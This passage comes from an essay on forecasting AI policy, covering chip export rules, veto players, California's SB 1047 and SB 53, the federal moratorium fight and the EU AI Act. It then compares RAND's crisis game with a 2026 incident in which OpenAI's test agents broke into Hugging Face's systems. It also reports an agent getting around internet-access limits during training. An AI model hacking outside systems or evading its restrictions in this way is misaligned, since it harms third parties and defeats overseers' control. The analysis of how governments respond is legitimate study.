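It was also not possible to infer how good China's chips would be from the fact that it would build its own. The day after the H200 decision, McGuire told a CFR briefing that China didn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years. Chinese engineers whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai in July 2026 described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leaders. Projections from the US Congress put a Chinese equivalent of the H200 in 2028. Neither forecast has been settled yet, and both assume that China's access to foreign chipmaking equipment stays roughly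 as it is. One of the three bills now before Congress would restrict that access further.

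## AI laws in the United States and the European Union

American chip rules changed direction so often partly because a few officials can rewrite them. Changing a statute normally requires many more people to agree, so the usual forecast is no change. That forecast has been good for AI laws over a few months, but less useful for predicting what a particular governor will sign. It becomes ambiguous once a law has passed but hasn't yet taken effect.

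### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis popularised the term *veto player* for a person or institution that must agree before a policy can change. A US federal law usually needs a majority in the House of Representatives, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. Committee chairs and party leaders can also stop a bill before any vote. An EU law needs a proposal from the European Commission and the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

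Suppose a law needs four veto players, and each has an independent 50% chance of being willing in any given year. All four are willing in 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of years. A forecaster who says 6.25% every year can expect a Brier score of 0.059, which is very good, but still has little idea when the law will pass. The chance that it has passed by the end of year *t* is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - (1 - 0.0625)^t$$

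The median date for the change is year 11, and the middle 80% of the distribution runs from year 2 to year 36. A fifth veto player would halve the yearly chance of change and move the median to year 22. Each extra veto player therefore makes it safer to forecast no change in a given year, but harder to predict when the change will happen.

An election or a frightening accident can shift several veto players at once, so a law can pass quickly after years of inaction. If all four always changed their minds together, the yearly chance of passage would be 50%, rather than the 6.25% for independent players. There are too few past AI laws to estimate how closely real veto players move together.

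Over short periods, forecasting that Congress will not change AI law has worked well. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* records a final crowd forecast of a 1% chance that a federal law regulating AI would pass in 2025. None passed by the initiative's criteria, so the forecast's squared error was 0.0001.

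### One governor and two bills

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. It would have applied to companies that spent $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one, according to Andrews in *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. He was the only person left who could block it, and he had given few clues about what he would do. When reporters asked him about the bill in May, he equivocated, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

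The base rate for vetoes suggested that Governor Newsom would sign the bill, but he vetoed it. In an online discussion called *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one participant noted that California governors vetoed about 15% of bills and asked why anyone would put the chance much higher. People betting on a veto replied that this bill was unusual because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had denounced it, and more Democratic legislators than usual had voted no or not voted. One of them put the chance of a veto at about 80% and another at about 60%.

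On 20 September, bettors on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, put the chance that Governor Newsom would veto California's SB 1047 at 77%, the chance that he would sign it at 17%, and the chance that it would become law unsigned at 6% (Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*). Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so the forecast's squared error was 0.053. A forecaster who had stuck to a 15% chance of a veto would have had an error of 0.72. The 1% chance of enactment now shown on Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier* (2024) is not evidence of foresight, because it is the value from when the question closed, the day after the veto.

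Two reasonable rules of thumb supported opposite forecasts for SB 1047. Governors sign most of the bills that reach them, but most attempts to impose a new kind of regulation on a powerful industry fail. This is another example of the reference-class problem, and people who knew the details of the case made better forecasts than the simple base rate did.

Newsom's explanation for vetoing SB 1047 was a poor guide to what he would do next. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Zvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, didn't believe him and suspected lobbying or presidential ambitions. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is also limited to very large developers. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in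 yearly revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations. That fits Zvi's suspicion, but SB 53 was also a much lighter law. It requires companies to publish and follow safety policies, and it omits SB 1047's liability provisions.

The same message also promised more legislation, and Newsom kept that promise. He asked a group of experts for recommendations and later signed SB 53, which drew on their report. Zvi had correctly expected Newsom to regulate again, but he thought the law would restrict particular uses of AI, which SB 53 does not do.

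Forecasts of SB 53 improved as the decision approached. At the end of January 2025, Manifold's question *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* stood at 51%. In early September Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75% confident that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on 29 September, though he had until the middle of October. If he had signed it three days later, Ball's squared error would have been 0.563 instead of 0.063, even though the same law would have been enacted.

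Forecasters did worse on New York, where on 8 June 2025 traders on Manifold put the chance of a state AI safety law that year at 24%. The legislature passed one, the RAISE Act, the same month, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a narrower version.

| Forecast | Date | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 20 September 2024 | 77% | Yes | 0.053 |
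| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 31 January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.240 |
| Newsom signs SB 53 by the end of September | Early September 2025 | 75% | Yes | 0.063 |
| New York passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 8 June 2025 | 24% | Yes | 0.578 |

The four forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.23, little better than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. They are too few to establish much, especially since two are about the same bill and some come from markets with few traders. But we would expect a high error when a single person decides. If the true chance of the SB 1047 veto was 77%, even a forecaster who knew that would have an expected score of 0.18.

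The total number of state AI laws is easier to forecast than the fate of any one bill. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* reports more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025. If 1,000 bills each have an independent 10% chance of becoming law, about 100 will pass, and the total will fall between 81 and 119 roughly 95% of the time. An individual governor's motives, such as ambition or a dislike of lobbyists, hardly affect the total.

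That calculation fails if one decision can cancel all the laws at once. If there is a 25% chance that Congress blocks all of about 100 state AI laws, the expected number in force is about 75, but the likely outcomes are none or about 100. In 2025 Congress came close to making such a decision.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016. Fortune (2025) reported that the moratorium was unlikely to pass the Senate. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for budget matters. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises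 on its rules, was likely to decide that a ban on state AI laws had too little to do with the budget.

Senator Ted Cruz tried to avoid this by tying the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding for the states. Many insiders, including Senator John Cornyn and Vice President JD Vance, still predicted that the moratorium would not survive, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. But the parliamentarian allowed it. Jason Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide and was lobbying against the moratorium, said he had "never seen that before".

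Opponents now needed every Democrat and four Republicans. On the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the Republican critics, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that this version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The post *Senate Strikes Potential AI Moratorium* argues that the five-year version could have passed narrowly if events had gone slightly differently.

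The forecast was therefore right that the moratorium would fail, but wrong about why. It still gets full credit under Brier scoring. A campaign group that had trusted the forecast and left the matter to the parliamentarian would have had about ten days to find four Republican votes.

Precedent was a better reason to expect the moratorium to fail. The Carnegie Endowment studied past cases in which Congress overrode state laws and found that Congress usually replaces them with a federal rule. It also found that Congress is most likely to act when an industry fears many different state rules more than one federal rule, and when those state rules have begun to multiply but are not yet entrenched. The moratorium offered no federal rule, so a forecaster who knew this history could have predicted its failure without guessing what the parliamentarian would do.

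The margin of the Senate vote to remove the AI moratorium would have been almost impossible to forecast, because the 100 senators weren't deciding independently. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* reports an account from Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the moratorium, that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face once the deal had collapsed. The vote might have been close a day earlier. The one senator who voted the other way was opposing all amendments on principle. The total number of state laws is predictable because many separate decisions average out, but this doesn't happen when everyone is watching the same few people.

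Senators kept changing the moratorium's text, which made it difficult even to write a forecasting question about it. In Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025), the creator had to decide whether a financial penalty counted as a ban. By 27 June he had ruled that a penalty of at most $500 million per state would not count and that one of $40 billion might, so a trader could have predicted the vote correctly and still lost the bet because of how he defined a ban.

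### The executive order and Colorado's law

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in late 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* judged that any new moratorium would probably need to come with some real federal AI policy to have a chance. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

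A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but the order can't repeal a state law. By using one, Trump avoided the members of Congress who could have blocked a bill, but he had to persuade judges instead. The same preference for acting without Congress led to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026.

It was easy to guess that the most likely target was Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring. Experts at the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that it was the only example of a bad state law that the order cited, and that Colorado had already delayed it. In August 2025 legislators moved its start to June 2026, and MultiState's *California's AI Bills Face Final Judgment* said that they would probably weaken it before it took effect.

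On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case against the law, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days after that. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, reports that legislators then advanced a narrower replacement, which he expected the governor to sign. MultiState had correctly predicted the direction of change, but a lawsuit by an AI company would have been much harder to foresee.

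Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* put the chance of a federal law overriding state AI rules at 38% in November 2025 and 24% by March 2026, though few people were trading in either month. Even a trader certain that Congress would not act could have been wrong about whether Colorado's law would survive, because a court can block a state law without action by Congress.

At the start of 2026, McGuire, Duffy and colleagues listed several other state laws in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*: an Illinois rule, effective in January, requiring employers to disclose decisions made with AI; Colorado's law, due in June; and California's rules on labelling AI content, due by August. They also expected the EU's rules for high-risk AI to take full effect in August. Enforcement in Colorado and the EU did not begin on schedule.

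### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft banned a few uses of AI and set duties for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The final law kept the draft's division into levels of risk. A forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have expected that, since legislators usually find it easier to amend a proposal than to replace it.

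The Council's members had been discussing draft rules for general-purpose AI for months when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They adopted a position that covered such AI on 6 December. Someone who followed the drafts closely could have expected some rules before the public had heard of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success probably made the final rules stricter. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for extensive duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

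The member states could still block the law. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules with codes of conduct. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population. These three already represented enough people, so they needed only one more government. In December, negotiators reached a deal that kept binding rules, with extra duties for the most powerful models. A month before the deal, a forecaster could have known the stated position of everyone able to help block the law and still have been unsure whether the rules would pass.

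The EU's AI Act presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it grows tenfold in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers models that are no longer unusual. In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Ball writes that the threshold in California's SB 1047 was out of date before Newsom vetoed the bill. A legislator who writes a threshold into law is also forecasting the technology, and correcting that forecast takes another law unless officials have the power to change the number.

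The duties for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products that already had safety rules. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the delay became law on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into those products. The same law made the Act stricter in one respect by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

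Forecasters had seen the general direction. In 2024, the State of AI Report forecast a softer AI Act, which proved partly correct. The incentives were visible well before the final deal. Companies wanted more time, officials could not easily enforce duties without standards, and legislators could vote for a delay without admitting that the law was a mistake. Colorado's legislators also postponed their law before agreeing to replace it.

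The prediction from "nothing changes" is less clear. It could mean that the law stays as written and companies' new duties begin on 2 August 2026, or that companies carry on as before, which would require a delay. The first reading follows from the theory of veto players, because postponing a law takes the same approvals as passing one. That prediction was wrong because veto players block a change only if some of them prefer the existing law, and the institutions that had agreed on the Act also found it easy to agree on more time.

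### Voters, advocates and data centres

Elected officials may change their positions if enough voters care about AI. McGuire and colleagues predicted that AI would become a leading driver of American political debate in 2026. Ball expected people to oppose AI through local campaigns against data centres, and expected some states to introduce laws limiting the centres and ambitious politicians in both parties to take up the cause.

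Ball's essay also compares his technical and political forecasts. At the start of 2025 he had predicted that AI models would rank among the best human coders by some measures, begin automating research inside AI companies and discover new mathematics. He judged that all of this had happened in some form by the end of the year. When he discussed how governments would respond by the 2030s, he called the evolution of American politics "too difficult to predict". He was still confident that the vast majority of existing statutes would be in force in 2030, that lawsuits would move no faster than they do now, and that the average politician would be broadly hostile to the AI industry.

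In *Powerless Predictions*, AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that people who worry about AI should make more use of their political forecasts. He thinks they are good at predicting AI progress but rarely turn those predictions into a political strategy. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, safety advocates campaigned as if the politics of the moment would last. They didn't anticipate that profitable uses of AI would make governments keener on it, which he blames for the failure of the international safety summits once France took over. They also didn't foresee that AI policy would become partisan, which led Trump to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Leicht thinks they could have seen much of this coming if they had taken "their own predictions of political salience" a little more seriously.

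Leicht has the advantage of hindsight, since he lists failures that had already happened and cites no probabilities given beforehand. Predictions of salience have also been too high. Respondents to AI Digest's survey expected far more public concern in 2025 than Gallup found, so an organisation that had planned for a public outcry that year would have been too early. Knowing that AI will matter more to politicians also isn't enough to predict which side they will take. In Leicht's own example, more capable AI made governments less interested in restricting it.

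Leicht is more persuasive about timing. He thinks AI laws pass mainly during short "policy windows", such as the weeks after a serious misuse of AI or the first obvious wave of job losses. That matches how veto players behave when one event moves several of them together. An organisation can't prepare for every window, so he wants each organisation to bet on a single path. A group that expects job losses, for example, would work with trade unions long before they came. He accepts that a group whose bet fails may become nearly obsolete. The advice makes sense for advocates as a whole only if different groups make different bets, so that nobody has to know in advance which political response will come.

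The fight over the moratorium shows how hard it can be to predict which issues a policy window will be about. According to *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the senators and commentators who defeated it talked about children's safety, copyright and the power of large technology companies, and hardly mentioned catastrophic risks. Safety advocates got the result they wanted largely because other people opposed the moratorium for different reasons.

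After the December 2025 executive order, Leicht told the Carnegie Endowment that the order could either push Congress to act or encourage opponents to hold out until after the November 2026 midterm elections. Both outcomes were plausible, and they implied opposite forecasts for 2026.

The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would sway some of those midterm elections. Protests, and the bus tour for local control over data centres, support the weaker forecast that such opposition would grow. The forecast that it would sway elections is difficult to score even with complete results, because a vote count doesn't show how people would have voted if nobody had planned a data centre nearby. In November 2025, for example, voters in Georgia replaced two Republicans on the commission that sets electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres'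 demand for power. But Democrats also did well that day in Virginia and New Jersey, so a national swing could have contributed as much to the Georgia result. Whether a named county will ban new data centres by a certain date would be much easier to settle, but the answer would reveal less about how much AI matters to voters.

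## A simulated AI crisis and a real one

Leicht expects AI laws to pass mainly in the weeks after a shock, such as a serious misuse of AI. The closest thing to such a shock so far was probably in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a year earlier, RAND researchers had asked officials and analysts to act out the US government's response to an attack by AI agents. Comparing this exercise with the real incident gives some idea of whether crisis games help forecast real decisions.

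### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" game

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour game that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, an attack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. US agencies can't say who is responsible, but the players still have to advise the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows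 their goals.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

These responses are incompatible, because the United States can't mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. The players therefore wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. When they were unsure whether more attacks were coming, they tended to favour more aggressive action.

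This makes a response hard to forecast. Even someone who knows what every department would want in each case also has to predict what officials will believe about the attacker in the first few days, and those beliefs may be wrong.

Smith and colleagues ran the game to learn which judgements the players found difficult, which capabilities they wished they had, and which plans somebody should write in advance, not to predict what a government would do. Notetakers recorded the discussions, but the published results don't include a count of how many players chose each option. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group of 12 included only one official. The game was therefore quite weak even as a sample of how officials would behave.

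Smith and colleagues did make one forecast when explaining why the games were worth running. They thought US policy on AGI was more likely to develop through crises and specific incidents than through rules made in advance. They gave no probability or date.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public the next day.

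OpenAI later said that its models had also got into accounts on four other services, but that it had found no evidence of wider effects on those services. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises an independent assessment that METR published on 26 August. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents had taken part. Their assessment mainly covered 7 to 13 July and didn't establish when OpenAI first knew that its agents were misbehaving.

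### Reactions up to December 2026

Many things happened in the following months that look like reactions to the attack. The evidence that the attack caused them varies a lot.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence that the attack caused it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Fairly strong, from the timing |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | Moderate, since it had another reason too |
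| 9–10 September | Two senators demand information from OpenAI | Strong, since both cite the attack |
| Late September | The United States and China agree to hold talks on AI | Weak |
| Late September | AI companies sign the White House accord | Weak |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry | None, since the inquiry started earlier |
| 4 October | Trump names the head of a Super Intelligence Force | Weak |
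| Early December | Three serious bills on advanced AI are before Congress | Moderate for some clauses |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and gave OpenAI until 1 October to produce documents. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, cited the attack when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about its models' risks.

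Even so, the attack doesn't fully explain why the senators acted when they did. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) called for an investigation on 30 July, but Hawley's letter came 50 days after OpenAI's disclosure. By then he could quote METR's assessment. The day before Hawley wrote, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was resigning because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. The Associated Press judged that lawmakers also seemed to be responding to Coxon.

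The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems a company offers to others. It would probably not have applied to the attack, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. This suggests that the bill's sponsors had mostly been thinking about other dangers and that the attack gave them a good opportunity to introduce it.

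OpenAI's own pauses are harder to interpret. Besides delaying its largest planned run, it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. The attack was presumably one reason. Another was that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access on the 20th, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026).

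*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Because the inquiry became public on 30 September, it could easily be mistaken for a response to the attack.

Trump's response was to ask the industry to police itself. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord that he and six chief executives signed in September as largely about voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The attack may have helped bring it about, but AI leaders were also publicly debating the speed of progress that autumn. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that in November Trump called AI "almost completely good" and said "we have to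 watch it". He also opposed anything that would "control or stifle" it. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the name the administration prefers for AI.)

Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump chose Clayton to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body. Its duties include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. That is close to what RAND's players wanted. In early December the Force gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

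A separate Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, has less to do with July's events. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will deal with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraud. None of these was behind the attack on Hugging Face.

The talks with China have another plausible origin. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations, shortly before their leaders met. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the agreement on 26 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing methods for testing models and setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). The attack was a good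 reason to want such a channel, but these accounts don't show that it led to the talks. Bessent also said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, though VOA notes that no written statement included this.

The proposals in Congress changed quickly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a September draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The next day, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills by 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place.

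One of the three, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a description that closely fits the attack on Hugging Face. Another, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a draft from June, before the attack. The Associated Press also attributes some of Congress's urgency that week to the hearings about Nvidia's chief executive. Lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should include.

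### Comparing the game with the attack

| | RAND's game | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 26 deaths, and damage to infrastructure worldwide | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in accounts on four other services |
| Attribution | AI agents, a week after the first turn | OpenAI's agents, a week after the attack ended |
| First to act | The National Security Council | The companies, then members of Congress |
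| Measures | Players wanted shutdowns, stronger defences, counterattacks and help from China | Inquiries, training pauses, voluntary audits and talks with China |

Attribution took a week in both cases, but the match is not evidence of the game's accuracy, because RAND wrote the week into its scenario. In the real case, the answer was in OpenAI's own records, and OpenAI published it within five days of Hugging Face's disclosure. The dilemma that divided RAND's players therefore had little time to develop, and the game's main finding is still untested. The dilemma might have developed if the agents had belonged to a company that stayed silent, or if people had died while the attacker was unknown.

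The game also couldn't have shown who would act first, because its players started as the National Security Council, with a crisis already under way and options from their staff. Much of the real response came from participants the game left out, such as an AI company deciding whether to stop training and a senator who wrote a letter after seven weeks.

RAND's players did better at identifying what the government would need, which the game was meant to explore. Many of them said that AI expertise was concentrated in companies, and that officials would depend on the owners of affected systems for information. After the real attack, the main independent account came from three outside researchers whom OpenAI had let in. Hawley complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the researchers couldn't question the main model involved. All four groups of players had wanted a back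 channel to China about rogue AI, and the two governments were planning something similar by November.

RAND normally sets these games 12 to 18 months in the future, and AI agents did carry out a cyberattack without human orders a little over a year after the first runs. But RAND chose the scenario because the danger was large and never said how likely it was, and the real attack was far less harmful than the simulated one, so this should not count as a successful technology forecast.

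That difference in harm is one reason a single comparison can't validate or refute crisis games. If officials reacted less forcefully than RAND's players, the players may exaggerate, or a break-in at a company may draw a milder response than 26 deaths. The real crisis, like any run of a game, could also have gone differently from the same start.

Some invented numbers show how little one comparison can prove. Suppose that a useful game matches a real crisis on a given feature 70% of the time, while a useless game matches it 50% of the time. One match multiplies the odds that games are useful by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4. Someone who started at 50% should move to about 58%. It would take nine matches in a row to pass 95%:

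$$1.4^9 \approx 20.7, \qquad \frac{20.7}{1 + 20.7} \approx 0.95$$

The four rows in the table above all come from the same event, so they aren't four separate tests. A fair test would compare many games with many crises, using features chosen before each crisis happened.

### Two opposite errors about warnings

Forecasters of disaster often assume that people will carry on as before while a visible danger approaches. In 2016 the researcher Stefan Schubert called this error *sleepwalk bias*. His examples included Karl Marx, who expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert a revolution, and the year-2000 computer bug, which programmers worked hard to fix.

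Schubert suggested two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it. People also confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says "There will be a disaster" may mean "there will be a disaster unless somebody acts", and if people then act and prevent it, the warning looks like a bad prediction.

A public forecast of disaster can even be impossible to get right. Suppose the risk is 60% unless the government acts, which would cut it to 10%, and the government will act only if forecasters publish a probability of at least 50%. If they publish 50% or more, the government acts and the risk falls to 10%, so the forecast is too high. If they publish a lower figure, the risk stays at 60%, so the forecast is too low. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional forecasts, such as "60% if the government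 doesn't act and 10% if it does", which stay accurate whatever the government decides.

Schubert's examples don't show how common the bias is. They are disasters that people expected and that mostly didn't happen, and someone could list others that happened despite clear warnings, such as the collapse of major fisheries. He claimed only that forecasters too often expect people to sleepwalk into disaster, not that people never do.

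A frightening AI incident will not necessarily produce regulation, because lawmakers have to notice it, agree on what it means, and then agree on a law. Advocates sometimes call such an incident a "warning shot", meaning a failure serious enough to alarm governments but not bad enough to be a catastrophe.

The attack on Hugging Face gives some evidence against both errors. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within two days, so a forecast of no reaction would have been wrong. A forecast of a federal law by early December would also have been wrong, because there was none 136 days after OpenAI's disclosure, even though 64% of Americans in a September poll said that AI was developing too fast.

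The forecasts made beforehand are too vague to settle much more. The State of AI Report's forecast of an emergency NATO or UN debate after an AI-driven cyberattack was scored as only partly correct. RAND's expectation that policy would develop through incidents looks reasonable, but almost any policy could confirm it. Leicht's idea of short policy windows fits the burst of bills better than it fits the lack of laws. The AI Futures Project's view that major government intervention was unlikely before an automated research engineer depends on what counts as "major". None of these forecasts came with a published probability, so they can't be given Brier scores.

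Schubert thinks people usually manage to prevent the disaster itself, as well as responding with hearings and bills. There is little evidence on this, and it is not very reassuring, since another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions two months after the company learned about the first attack.

The severity of an incident seems to be a poor guide to how forceful the response will be. The US government's most forceful action against an AI model in 2026 was the June export-control order against Anthropic, over a jailbreak that Anthropic said had exposed only minor flaws. The attack on Hugging Face a month later was much more serious, but the government's main response was a voluntary accord.

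The number of veto players, the people or institutions that can block an action, may explain more. The executive branch could issue the June order alone. Two representatives can introduce a bill in two days, and a senator can open an inquiry with a letter. A law has many more veto players. In January Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, four short of the 60 needed to end debate. So even after a shock, "no new federal law within a few months" was probably the right forecast. But this rule doesn't predict when the quicker responses will come, since Hawley could have written his letter in July.

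A longer deadline could change the result. Ted Cruz, who led the attempt to block state AI laws in 2025, now says he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt advanced AI development, told Associated Press that when resistance to regulation breaks, "it's going to break dramatically". If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the attack contributed, because more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote in November, and the Nvidia scandal has given Congress another reason to act.

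### Building abilities instead of predicting crises

Even if nobody can predict which AI crisis will come or how officials will react, governments can develop capabilities that would help in many crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing them. Defence and disaster planners already use *capability-based planning*, which means deciding what a government must be able to do across a wide range of scenarios, without first ranking the scenarios by likelihood.

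Mengesha and colleagues take their main example of the usual approach going wrong from Britain. An influenza pandemic topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, so the forecast of a pandemic was roughly right. But the preparations didn't anticipate a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. They argue that even the likeliest scenario rarely arrives as planners imagined it, so preparing narrowly is risky. Listing what a government would need in a crisis is much easier than predicting how the crisis will arrive. If an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, somebody would have to detect it, and one agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to shut the computers down.

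The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class, planners vary three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these are whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the combination of unintended harm, few actors and no human approval, so the library could include a similar scenario without anyone having predicted the attack.

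Raters then judge each capability in each scenario. They record whether it meets a need (*A*, 1 or 0), how effective it would be (*E*, from 1 to 3) and how much harm it would do to others (*X*, from 1 to 3). A government that wants measures it won't regret can rank each capability *c* by the share of the scenarios *S* in which it helps without doing serious harm:

$$\text{share}(c) = \frac{\left|\{s \in S : A_{cs} = 1,\ E_{cs} \ge 2,\ X_{cs} \le 2\}\right|}{|S|}$$

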